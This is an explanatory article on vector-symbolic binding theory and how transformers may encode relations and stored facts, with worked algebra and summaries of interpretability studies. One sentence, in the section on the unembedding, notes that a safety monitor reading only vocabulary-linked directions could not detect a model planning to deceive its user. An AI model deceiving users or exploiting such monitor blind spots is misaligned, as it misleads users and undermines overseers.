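# Vector-symbolic binding theory and how transformers encode relations and facts

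## Binding, bundling and the parts of a transformer

A vector-symbolic architecture (VSA) stores structured information, such as a sentence or a database record, in a single high-dimensional vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each symbol has its own vector, and a small, fixed set of operations combines these vectors into new ones. Researchers working across cognitive science and neural networks developed most of these schemes in the 1990s, long before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Transformers also compute with long vectors, and their output also depends on which items are related and how. Whether they handle these relations in roughly the way VSA theory describes is an empirical question.

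### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding one vector per word. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" come out identical, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues observe in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026):

e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) = e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats)

Addition ignores order. The same trouble affects 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P then Q" and "if Q then P".

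The same problem arises in vision when a scene holds several objects. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example of a network with one feature per colour and one per shape. A red apple and a green pear activate the features red, green, apple and pear, but so do a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the "superposition catastrophe", and Frank Rosenblatt described a simple form of it in 1961.

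One solution is to give each position its own block of units. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) gives the example of NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce English. Its input had a separate pool of units for each letter in a seven-letter window. Smolensky objects that such pools are really registers, as in an ordinary computer, and lose the advantages of spreading information over many units. Another solution is to have a separate vector for every combination, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are two different concepts. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work this way, because they would need an enormous number of concepts. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, there would be a million vectors, and a network whose training data never included "scientist" as a subject would have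 no vector for it.

Smolensky wanted a general rule that builds the vector for any combination of word and position from a vector for each. The work began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were inadequate for representing structure.

### The operations

In this literature a position in a structure is a *role* and the item that occupies it is a *filler*. *Binding* joins a role vector and a filler vector into one vector that stands for the pair, and *unbinding* recovers one of them given the other. *Bundling* adds vectors, and the sum stays similar to each vector that went into it. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, state the recipe as binding followed by summation. With r for roles, f for fillers and ⊗ for whatever binding operation a scheme uses, it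 reads:

S = r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂ + … + rₖ ⊗ fₖ

The vector S has the same number of dimensions however many pairs it holds. This is convenient, but it also causes the main defect. Because the pairs are superimposed, reading out one filler also brings in noise from the others, called *crosstalk*.

Binding has to behave quite differently from bundling. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) lists three properties that Tony Plate, one of the founders of the field, required of binding. The bound vector resembles neither of its parts, similar parts give similar bound vectors, and binding has an inverse. If the bound vector resembled its parts, cats-as-subject would look much like plain cats, and the sum would again be close to a bag of words.

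Everything here leans on one fact about high-dimensional spaces, which is that random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal. For vectors whose D components are all +1 or −1, a handy measure of similarity, as in *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022), is the inner product divided by D:

sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_D b_D) / D

A vector scores 1 with itself, while two random vectors score about 0, and their score tends to get closer to 0 as D grows. Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, notes that two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of only 50. A random vector can therefore represent a new symbol, with almost no risk of resembling a vector already in use.

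*Permutation*, which shuffles the components of a vector in a fixed way, marks order. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (Kanerva, 2025) describes an experiment that combines it with multiplication and addition. The researchers gave each of the 26 letters, plus the space, a random vector of 10,000 +1s and −1s. For every three-letter sequence in a text, they shuffled the first letter's vector twice and the second's once, left the third unchanged, and multiplied the three component by component. They added up the results over about a million bytes of text per language to get a profile vector for each of 21 European languages. They then built a vector for each test sentence in the same way and picked the language with the most similar profile. This identified the correct language for 97.3% of 21,000 sentences, and the full experiment took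 under eight minutes on a laptop.

Unbinding from a sum returns a noisy vector, so most VSA computations end with *clean-up*, which finds the closest match in the vocabulary of known vectors and replaces the noisy vector with it. Without clean-up, errors would accumulate from step to step.

### Four ways to bind

The schemes differ mostly in the binding operation. In the table, r is a role vector and f a filler vector, both with D components. In the convolution formulas, subscripts run from 0 to D − 1 and are taken modulo D.

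| Scheme | Binding | Recovering f, given the role | Numbers in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Tᵢⱼ = fᵢ rⱼ | f = T r, for r of length 1 | D² |
| Circular convolution | cⱼ = Σₘ rₘ fⱼ₋ₘ | fⱼ ≈ Σₘ rₘ cⱼ₊ₘ | D |
| Elementwise multiplication of +1/−1 vectors | cⱼ = rⱼ fⱼ | fⱼ = rⱼ cⱼ | D |
| Matrix binding | c = Mᵣ f, with a matrix Mᵣ for each role | f = Mᵣᵀ c, for orthogonal Mᵣ | D |

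The tensor product is Smolensky's proposal. It multiplies every component of the filler by every component of the role and keeps all the products, in a matrix. A sum of such matrices is a *tensor product representation* (TPR). To see why unbinding works, multiply the sum by one of the role vectors, say r₂:

(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + f₃r₃ᵀ) r₂ = f₁(r₁·r₂) + f₂(r₂·r₂) + f₃(r₃·r₂)

If the role vectors have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, every inner product on the right is 0 except r₂·r₂, which is 1, so unbinding recovers f₂ exactly. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, add that linear independence is enough if one unbinds with a different set of vectors, each chosen to have inner product 1 with its own role vector and 0 with the others.

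In the simplest case the three role vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix for "cats chase dogs" then has the vector for cats in its first column, chase in its second and dogs in its third, and the matrix for "dogs chase cats" has them in the opposite order. This is the register scheme again. Rotating the role vectors mixes the columns, so no single number belongs to any one word any more, but unbinding works exactly as before. McCoy and colleagues emphasise this because it means that a network's activations could have a tidy role–filler organisation that a person inspecting the numbers would not see.

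The drawback is that each binding makes the representation D times larger. With D = 1,000, a single bound pair takes up a million numbers, and binding that pair to a further role, as nested phrases require, takes a billion. Later schemes compress the matrix back into D numbers.

Plate did this with circular convolution, in a design called holographic reduced representations. For D = 3 the formula in the table gives

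c₀ = r₀f₀ + r₁f₂ + r₂f₁
c₁ = r₀f₁ + r₁f₀ + r₂f₂
c₂ = r₀f₂ + r₁f₁ + r₂f₀

The three sums contain all nine products from the matrix, each exactly once, grouped in threes along diagonals that wrap around. Unbinding substitutes these sums into the recovery formula. The terms in which a role component is multiplied by itself add up to fⱼ(r₀² + r₁² + r₂²), which is close to fⱼ if the role vector has a length of about 1. The remaining terms act as noise, so unbinding does not recover the filler exactly, even from a single pair.

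Gayler (1998) introduced a simpler operator, elementwise multiplication, in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*. It keeps only the main diagonal of the matrix. If every component is +1 or −1, multiplying the product by one vector recovers the other exactly, because each component times itself is 1. The same operation therefore binds and unbinds. For example, if r = (+1, −1, −1, +1) and f = (+1, +1, −1, −1), their product is (+1, −1, +1, −1), and multiplying that by r gives (+1, +1, −1, −1), which is f. For strings of 0s and 1s, the equivalent is exclusive-or, which Kanerva uses.

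Matrix binding represents each role with a square matrix instead of a vector. Stephen Gallant and T. Wendy Okaywe described it in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015). The word vectors in a phrase are added together, and the role's matrix, which might be 1,000 by 1,000, multiplies the sum. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) gives an example in which an actor matrix multiplies the sum of "the", "clever" and "researcher", a verb matrix multiplies "saw", and an object matrix multiplies the sum of "the", "large" and "elephant". It also explains that if the matrices are merely random, one may have much larger entries than another, so that the actor obscures the object. Nesting makes this worse because it multiplies matrices together. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A permutation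 is one kind of orthogonal matrix, so shuffling a vector's entries can also serve as binding.

With vector multiplication, one can recover the role from the filler as easily as the filler from the role, but this is not true of matrix binding. The difference matters for relations. Kanerva notes that, for permutations, there is no practical way to work out from the sum which permutation goes with a given value. So, strictly speaking, matrix binding meets the definition of binding in only one direction.

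All four schemes are still closely related. Hiratani and Sompolinsky treat convolution and tensor products as cases of a single formula, in which every number in the result is a fixed weighted sum of the products fᵢrⱼ. McCoy and colleagues use a similarly general formula, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where ⊗ is the tensor product and W and b are a matrix and an offset that can be fitted freely. With a suitable W, this covers convolution and elementwise multiplication. It also covers matrix binding if each role has its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and W consists of the role matrices side by side. A good fit of this formula to a network's activations is therefore evidence for some kind of role–filler structure, but it doesn't show which binding operation the network uses.

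The choice of binding operator matters most when there are few pairs. Hiratani and Sompolinsky bound a single pair of random Gaussian vectors and measured the squared error after unbinding. The error was half the filler's variance with convolution and a fifth with the best operator found by their numerical search. When there were many pairs and the result was much smaller than the full matrix, no operator of this family did significantly better than one with random weights.

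### What is the dollar of Mexico?

Kanerva uses this question to show what the operations can do together. The original example has two facts about each country, its name and its currency. The version below follows Schlegel and colleagues, who add the capital, and uses elementwise multiplication (∘) of +1/−1 vectors as the binding operation.

Start by drawing nine random vectors, three for the roles (name, currency, capital) and six for the fillers, and put all nine in the clean-up vocabulary. Then bind each filler to its role and add:

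US = name ∘ usa + currency ∘ dollar + capital ∘ washington

MX = name ∘ mexico + currency ∘ peso + capital ∘ mexico-city

Each record is one vector of D numbers. To find the currency of Mexico, multiply its record by the currency vector. Multiplication distributes over addition, and currency ∘ currency is a vector of 1s, which drops out:

currency ∘ MX = peso + currency ∘ name ∘ mexico + currency ∘ capital ∘ mexico-city

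The first term is the answer. The other two are products that match nothing in the vocabulary, so they behave like random vectors. Clean-up compares the sum with all nine known vectors and returns the noise-free vector for peso, which is by far the closest.

The question about the dollar of Mexico is harder because it never mentions currency. One has to work out what the dollar is to the United States and then look for the same thing in Mexico. Multiplying the American record by dollar gives

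dollar ∘ US = currency + dollar ∘ name ∘ usa + dollar ∘ capital ∘ washington

and clean-up returns currency. From there the calculation above leads to peso. It is also possible to skip the intermediate clean-up and compute dollar ∘ US ∘ MX in one go. Three terms times three terms make nine, of which one is peso and eight are noise. In that case the product US ∘ MX acts as a reusable dictionary between the two countries. It contains usa ∘ mexico, dollar ∘ peso and washington ∘ mexico-city, so multiplying it by washington yields mexico-city, and so on. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the shortcut works only if binding undoes itself, as elementwise multiplication of +1s and −1s does. With convolution or matrices one has to take the two-step route.

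The shortcut also has a problem with countries that share a currency. In the product of a French and a German record, euro ∘ euro is a vector of 1s. Multiplying the product by paris therefore gives a result that contains berlin, as it should, but also paris itself, at equal strength. Kanerva reports a failure with the same cause when inferring that someone's brother's brother is also their brother. The two-step route avoids this problem because clean-up returns the role "capital" before the German record is used.

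Kanerva also shows that explicit roles are unnecessary. The American record can be usa + dollar, and the Mexican record usa ∘ mexico + dollar ∘ peso. Multiplying the Mexican record by dollar gives peso plus noise. Here dollar serves as the role, and Mexico is in effect described by comparison with the United States. The algebra doesn't distinguish roles from fillers, so a researcher looking for role vectors inside a network cannot assume they will correspond to abstract categories like "currency".

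### How large the noise is

If the vectors are random, we can calculate how reliable the clean-up step is. The score of a candidate v is its similarity to the unbound vector currency ∘ MX. For peso, the first term contributes exactly 1. Each of the two noise terms contributes an average of D products that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its contribution has mean 0 and variance 1/D. The noise terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and peso's score has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/D).

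For a vector that has nothing to do with the query, all three terms are noise, and the score is 0 with a standard deviation of √(3/D). With k pairs in the record, the general result is

- right filler: 1, with standard deviation √((k − 1)/D)
- unrelated vector: 0, with standard deviation √(k/D)

For k = 3 and D = 1,000, this comes to 0.045 and 0.055. Even among 50,000 unrelated vectors, the highest score would typically be only about 0.23, far below 1. The one-step version of the Mexico question has nine terms, so its noise is √(9/1,000), or about 0.095, which is larger but still small compared with 1. Kanerva's bit counts agree with the formula, because a standard deviation of 50 bits in 10,000 corresponds to 0.01 on the similarity scale, which equals 1/√10,000.

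The noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs and shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. Kanerva estimates that in practice one can pack about ten or fewer vectors into a single vector and still readily recover them.

The calculation assumes that the vectors are random, but a trained network tends to learn similar vectors for words with related meanings. Suppose that the vectors for "currency" and "capital" had a similarity of 0.3. Unbinding "currency" from the vector for Mexico would then give Mexico City a score of about 0.3. Adding dimensions would not reduce that score, because this part of the crosstalk is systematic. The formula is best thought of as a baseline for a well-designed system, and a trained network could do better or worse.

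### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically one with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The currency of Mexico is the", a good model gives "peso" a high probability.

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors usually have some thousands of components. From there on, each position in the text has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer of the network computes an update and adds it on. If x is the vector at one position, a layer does this:

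x ← x + attention output, then x ← x + MLP output

Nothing overwrites the old contents. The vector at the top of the network is the sum of the token's original vector and all the updates from all the layers, in the same few thousand dimensions throughout. (Models also rescale vectors at several points to keep their size in check, a detail that makes the algebra less clean than it looks here.)

*Attention* is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For each position, the head takes the inner product of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes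 the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a head might produce a query at the last "the" that matches the key at "Mexico". Most of the weight then goes to that position, and the head adds information about Mexico to the vector from which the model makes its prediction.

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its basic form it has a large number of hidden neurons, usually several times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron n has an input vector wₙ and an output vector uₙ:

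MLP output = Σₙ g(wₙ · x) uₙ

The inner product measures how well x matches the neuron's input vector. The function g lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones, and the neuron adds its output vector scaled by the result. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two such matches together, but it still scales its output vector by the result.

The last part of a transformer is the *unembedding*, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the inner product of each with the final vector at the last position, then applies softmax to get probabilities. This resembles clean-up, which also compares a vector with a stored set of vectors.

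A transformer avoids the crudest form of the binding problem because "cats" and "dogs" sit at different positions, each with its own vector, and the model also receives information about those positions. But part of the problem remains. In the prompt "Ana lives in Lima. Ben lives in Oslo. Ana lives in", an attention head at the end can retrieve Lima rather than Oslo only if something links Lima with Ana. That link could be in the vector at "Lima", which would then have to hold both the city and some mark of its resident, or it could depend on the words' positions. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how the link is made.

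### Features as directions

Most work on what the vectors in a network represent starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*. In McCoy and colleagues' version, every concept has its own vector, and the network represents a combination of concepts as a weighted or unweighted sum of their vectors. In their two-dimensional example, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

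Many standard tools rely on this idea, including *linear probes*. To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's internal vectors for many inputs, labels each input with some property, such as whether the subject is plural, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's components that predicts the label. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the vectors contain the information in a form that a linear readout can recover. That alone does not show that the model uses the information. To show that, the researcher has to change the vector and see whether the output changes.

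A D-dimensional space has at most D mutually orthogonal directions, but language models appear to represent far more than D concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network gives its features slightly overlapping directions so that it can represent more features than it has dimensions. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few features are active at once. The arithmetic is the same as for crosstalk and relies on the same abundance of nearly orthogonal directions. The VSA literature uses the word differently. When Kanerva writes of computing "in superposition", he means working with sums of vectors, which is bundling. A network can bundle three features from a small orthogonal set without any superposition in the interpretability sense.

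As a theory of sentences, the plain form of the linear representation hypothesis can't distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", because a sum of concept vectors records which concepts are present but not how they fit together. VSA theory sums bound pairs instead of single concepts, and in that sense it extends the hypothesis. Most of the evidence for the plain version, such as successful probes for individual properties, fits both equally well. Distinguishing them requires tests in which the same items occur in different roles.

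### Relations in the prompt and facts in the weights

When a transformer completes a pair, the missing half can come from the prompt or from the model's weights. Given "Ana lives in Lima. Ben lives in Oslo. Ana lives in", the model has to link Ana to Lima while it processes the text, because no training text said where this Ana lives. The weights stay fixed, so the link is held in activations that last only as long as the computation. Such a link is an *in-context relation*. Given "The currency of Mexico is the", the model has to retrieve "peso" from its weights, because the word is not in the prompt. An association stored in the weights during training is a *stored fact*.

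A VSA-style account could be right about how transformers represent relations stated in a prompt and wrong about how they store facts in their weights, or the reverse. A prompt typically states a handful of relations, so k, the number of bound pairs in the sum, is small and the estimated noise is low. The weights have to hold far more facts. If they stored them as a sum of bound pairs, k would be the number of facts that share a given matrix, and crosstalk would become a serious constraint.

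Researchers also use different methods to study in-context relations and stored facts. For in-context relations, they can invent names and cities, generate thousands of prompts with known answers, and copy activations from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Stored facts are harder to control, because nobody chose which ones a commercial model would learn or how often each would appear in its training data. Some groups therefore train small models on invented facts, while others examine the weights of existing models or try to edit them.

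A model's answer may not reveal whether it copied a fact from the prompt or recalled it from its weights. If a prompt states that Mexico uses the peso and then asks for the currency, both give the same token. If the prompt instead states that Mexico uses the euro, the answer "euro" has to come from the text and "peso" from the weights.

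## How the theory maps onto a transformer, and what it predicts

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) matches the operations of a VSA with the parts of a transformer. In this account, a key is a role, and the value at the same position is its filler. A query is a cue for a role, the softmax weights perform a "soft" unbinding, and the residual stream bundles the results. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, corresponds to permutation.

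Dhayalkar calls the paper a conceptual synthesis, and it contains no experiments. Its explanations are also hard to test as they stand. Dhayalkar attributes good reasoning to attention that approximates binding, and confusion between variables to a breakdown of that approximation, so either outcome fits the theory. A test would have to measure how VSA-like a model is without looking at its answers. Dhayalkar suggests ways to do this, such as injecting known role–filler pairs and measuring how well a probe recovers each filler as the number of pairs grows.

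The individual correspondences vary a lot in quality. Some are exact algebra and others are loose analogies.

### Residual addition as bundling

The residual stream is a sum, but a VSA record is a sum of *bound pairs*, and the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that heads and neurons write bound pairs. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) describes a design that does guarantee it. The design replaces the vector at each position with a matrix that stores data vectors as a sum of outer products with key vectors, so the stream is a TPR by construction. In an ordinary transformer, any such structure has to come from training.

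The vectors in the sum are not random either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compared the directions that attention heads write to with those that later heads read from, in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. If the heads were oriented at random, their squared overlap would average 1/D. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from that average, some overlapping much more and others much less.

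### Attention as unbinding

For *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax, the correspondence is exact. After t tokens, the output for a query q is

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₜ(kₜ·q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) q

The left side weights each value by the match between its key and the query. The right side sums the outer products of values and keys, then multiplies the resulting matrix by the query. That matrix is a TPR with keys as roles and values as fillers, and the multiplication is Smolensky's unbinding. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, spell out this equivalence. Practical versions also transform the keys and queries and normalise the output, but they still read from a sum of outer products. Schlag and colleagues note only one difference, which is that Smolensky's scheme assumes someone already knows the symbolic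 structure, whereas a linear transformer learns all its vectors.

The equivalence brings the crosstalk with it, because a text with more tokens than the keys have components forces some keys to overlap. Plain addition has another problem, which is that it can't revise anything. If a text states that Ana lives in Lima and later that she has moved to Quito, the matrix returns Lima plus Quito. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the model read the old value first, v̄ = Wk, and write only the correction:

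W ← W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is 1, reading with k now gives v̄ + (v − v̄) = v. Reading with any key orthogonal to k gives the same result as before.

Unlike linear attention, the softmax attention in a standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token separately, in a cache that grows with the text. A head compares the query with each key, and only then combines the values. If the keys for Ana and Ben have length 1 and a similarity of 0.3, and the query equals Ana's key, linear attention returns Lima plus 0.3 times Oslo. A softmax head can learn longer keys and queries that multiply the scores by 10, which gives Lima a weight of about 0.999 and Oslo about 0.001. The head can separate the items far more sharply because they have never been added together.

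The softmax numerator can still be described as a readout from an infinitely large TPR, because the exponential of k·q is itself an inner product between transformed versions of k and q that have infinitely many components. But the transformed versions of distinct keys are always linearly independent, so the limit on storage disappears. This description is also useless as a hypothesis about what a particular model does, because it fits every softmax head whatever it has learned.

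Another difficulty is that attention outputs a weighted sum of values, which the keys affect only through the weights. In VSA terms, the head retrieves a filler without its role. Dhayalkar writes that each attention output corresponds to one or more bound pairs, but this is true only if something else marks the output as a bound pair.

Some released models contain both kinds of attention. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and its linear layers use a descendant of the correction rule above. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave the 9-billion-parameter version a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the network off after successive layers, it did no better than chance until they included one particular softmax layer. They then ran a prompt that asked about a different key, and copied the output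 of the linear layers just before that softmax layer, at the last position, into the run on the original prompt. This made the model answer the other question in 99% of cases.

The linear layers, the part of the model closest to a TPR, prepared the query, but softmax attention retrieved the answer from its cache. The model may rely on the cache because it also had to learn to handle much longer texts, since eight pairs alone should fit easily in a linear layer's memory.

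### Value and output matrices as matrix binding

What could mark a retrieved filler with its role is the head itself. It applies a value matrix and then an output matrix to each source vector. Call their product M. If several heads collect vectors y₁, y₂ and so on from other positions, the receiving vector becomes

x + M₁y₁ + M₂y₂ + …

This has the form of matrix binding, with one matrix per role. The clearest example is the *induction* mechanism, which lets a model that has seen "a b" predict b the next time a appears. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe it in these terms:

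1. At the position of b, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds M a. The vector there is now b + M a, or "b, preceded by a".
2. When a appears again, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches M a.
3. Most of the attention goes to the position that holds b + M a, and the head copies b.

M can be a large random matrix. Such a matrix turns a into a vector nearly orthogonal to a itself, which keeps "preceded by a" distinct from "a". In one simplified model, Bietti and colleagues froze M at its random starting values. They also trained ordinary small transformers on sequences in which certain letters always had the same successor within a sequence, but the successor could change from one sequence to the next. When the set of such letters was fixed, two-layer models predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy after the first occurrence, compared with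 about 55% for one-layer models.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the analogy between attention and matrix binding suggestive but inexact. Transformers apply nonlinear functions and rescaling between layers. Nothing ensures that the matrices of different heads are nearly orthogonal to each other or far from the identity matrix. If a head's matrix M were close to the identity, b + M a would be little more than an unordered sum of a and b. Each head's matrix also has low rank. In Pythia-6.9B, the residual stream is 32 times as wide as a head, so a head can pass on at most one thirty-second of the dimensions. Unlike an orthogonal matrix, a low-rank matrix has no exact inverse, so a later layer can recover only fillers that lie mostly within the subspace the head passes on.

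### The unembedding as clean-up

The unembedding resembles clean-up but happens only once, at the end. A VSA system typically cleans up after each unbinding, whereas a transformer passes its vectors through dozens of layers without replacing them with vocabulary entries. Text generation is closer to repeated clean-up, because the model picks a token and starts the next step from that token's noise-free embedding.

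Researchers often compare vectors from the middle of a network with the vocabulary to see which words they point towards. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a readout preserves roles, using sentences in which the same people swap between acting and being acted upon. The study isolated the part of each vector that a few vocabulary-linked directions could reconstruct. In all three models studied, linear probes identified the role almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but they did worse on the vocabulary-linked part than on a random subspace of the same size.

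This fits VSA theory, in which a bound vector resembles neither of its parts and clean-up works only after unbinding. It equally fits any other scheme that keeps roles outside the vocabulary-linked directions. Either way, a safety monitor that read only those directions could not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

### The MLP

Dhayalkar says little about MLPs beyond describing them as learned nonlinear re-encodings. This is a serious gap for a theory of stored facts. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as a short-term memory for the context and the MLP layers as a persistent one. Without the function g, the MLP formula would have the same form as linear attention:

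Σₙ (wₙ · x) uₙ = (u₁w₁ᵀ + u₂w₂ᵀ + …) x

The MLP would then be a TPR held in the weights, with each neuron storing one pair. But it would be too limited because, as Bietti and colleagues point out, a linear memory handles each item in a sum separately and so cannot give a particular *combination* its own output. If the input is just mexico + currency, a linear layer W returns W mexico + W currency. Changing the question from currency to capital would shift the output by the same vector for Mexico as for Japan. The layer might still rank peso first, by adding higher scores for Mexican things to higher scores for currencies, but it could not in general return the exact vector for every combination.

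A network can get around this in two ways. It can bind Mexico to currency before the layer reads them, as VSA theory would suggest. Or, without any binding, a neuron can use the nonlinearity to respond only if both are present, and then add peso to the stream.

### Matrices, tensors and references

Wattenberg and Viégas sort most proposals for how networks relate vectors to each other into three classes:

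- **Matrices.** The ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, with a fixed matrix for each place.
- **Tensors.** The pair becomes the outer product xyᵀ or a compressed version of it, such as circular convolution.
- **References across tokens.** The items stay at their own positions, and the vectors there contain information about which belongs with which.

Gallant and Okaywe presented matrix binding as a VSA, but Wattenberg and Viégas use the name only for the tensor class and for schemes with binary vectors. The labels matter here because Wattenberg and Viégas see obvious parallels between matrix binding and the output of an attention layer, but write that tensor techniques "don't obviously map to deep learning architectures". The evidence they cite was mixed, with largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and some positive ones for recurrent networks.

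A reference can be either a *pointer* or an *identifier*. A pointer gives the position of another token, so the vector at "Lima" might include the position of "Ana". An identifier is an arbitrary mark that two tokens share, like a matching key in two database tables. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that models reserve a low-rank subspace of the residual stream for such identifiers. The distinction between references and matrix binding is not sharp, since Wattenberg and Viégas write a pointer as tᵢ + A pⱼ, which is matrix binding applied to a position. A reference is distinctive because its vector encodes where to find the related item, which attention then has to fetch.

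If networks bind vectors, their features would be harder to find. Suppose there are 10,000 features and vectors have the form x + Ay. A *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a dictionary of directions from many activation vectors, would then tend to find 20,000 features, because each one appears both as itself and multiplied by A. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. With tensor binding there could be up to 100 million directions, one for each pair of features, and many would occur too rarely for the autoencoder to find. A long list of very specific features may therefore be a sign of bound pairs, but a network with a separate vector for each combination would also produce one.

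### Bundling and superposition

Bundling and superposition share the same arithmetic, but they differ in where the vectors come from and how a system copes with the overlap. A VSA has fixed random vectors and a clean-up vocabulary. A network learns its vectors and has no such list. In the standard account of superposition, nonlinear units suppress the interference instead. The simplest model of this reconstructs feature i as

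f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), summing over the other features j

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A slightly negative bᵢ pushes weak interference below zero, where it disappears.

That account works best when features are rare and unrelated, but features in real text are often related. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so some overlap between their vectors is useful. If |w|² for "Christmas" is 0.6 and its inner product with "December" is 0.4, "Christmas" gets the full score of 1 in a passage with both words. In a passage that mentions only "December", "Christmas" gets a false signal of 0.4, which the bias can filter out.

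The learned vectors formed clusters of related words, and the months formed a circle, as they do in real language models. The clusters were clear when the network had only 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the weight each arrangement needs. Keeping features separate takes a total squared weight of about 1 per feature, whereas sharing directions takes about 1 per dimension, which is far less when features far outnumber dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental from structural interference, and treats the geometry of features as a core mechanism that lets them coexist.

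The noise formula for random codes leaves out systematic crosstalk. This crosstalk can reflect real associations, and when the network makes an error, its answer will probably be related to the correct one.

None of this rules out role–filler structure, because roles and fillers can overlap in meaningful ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares (empty, own piece or opponent's piece) from the model's activations. Lee and colleagues instead fitted a TPR, with squares as roles and their contents as fillers, and matched the separate probes' 99% accuracy. The learned role vectors reflected the layout of the board's rows and columns,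 so they were not random codes.

It is less clear how much the TPR explains here. The separate probes use 192 directions, three per square, but 128 are enough because softmax ignores any constant added to all three scores. The smaller TPR probe that Lee and colleagues used for their interventions has 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, or 104 in total, which is a modest reduction. When they swapped one bound pair for another, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board with almost no errors. Edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well.

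### Six predictions and their rivals

A result like that one supports binding only if other accounts predict a different result. There are three main alternatives. A network might have one atomic vector for each combination, so cats-as-subject has no systematic connection to cats-as-object. It might use nonlinear units that recognise a combination and add the answer. Or it might leave items where they are and use pointers and attention to fetch them.

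Some apparently impressive evidence cannot separate binding from atomic vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider a network that encodes sequences of numbers. If its vectors are linearly transformed TPRs, then changing the middle number from 1 to 5 gives

h(2 5 7) − h(2 1 7) = W[(f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂]

where r₂ is the role vector for the second position. Everything else cancels, so the same difference should turn 3 1 0 into 3 5 0. The prediction is correct, but it also follows if "5 in second place" and "1 in second place" are two unrelated atomic vectors, since the other terms cancel in just the same way.

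Pairs left out when fitting the formula are a much better test of it. Zhang and McCoy held out some pairs, and their formula generalised to them. But the network had probably been trained on those pairs, so a stricter test would keep them out of its training data too.

VSAs with random codes predict near-orthogonality, but a TPR does not need it, because linearly independent roles are enough for exact unbinding. The results on Othello and on word lists therefore count against random codes but do not refute binding in general. The idea that each relation has its own operator comes specifically from matrix binding. The low rank of attention heads is a reason to expect any inverse to be approximate.

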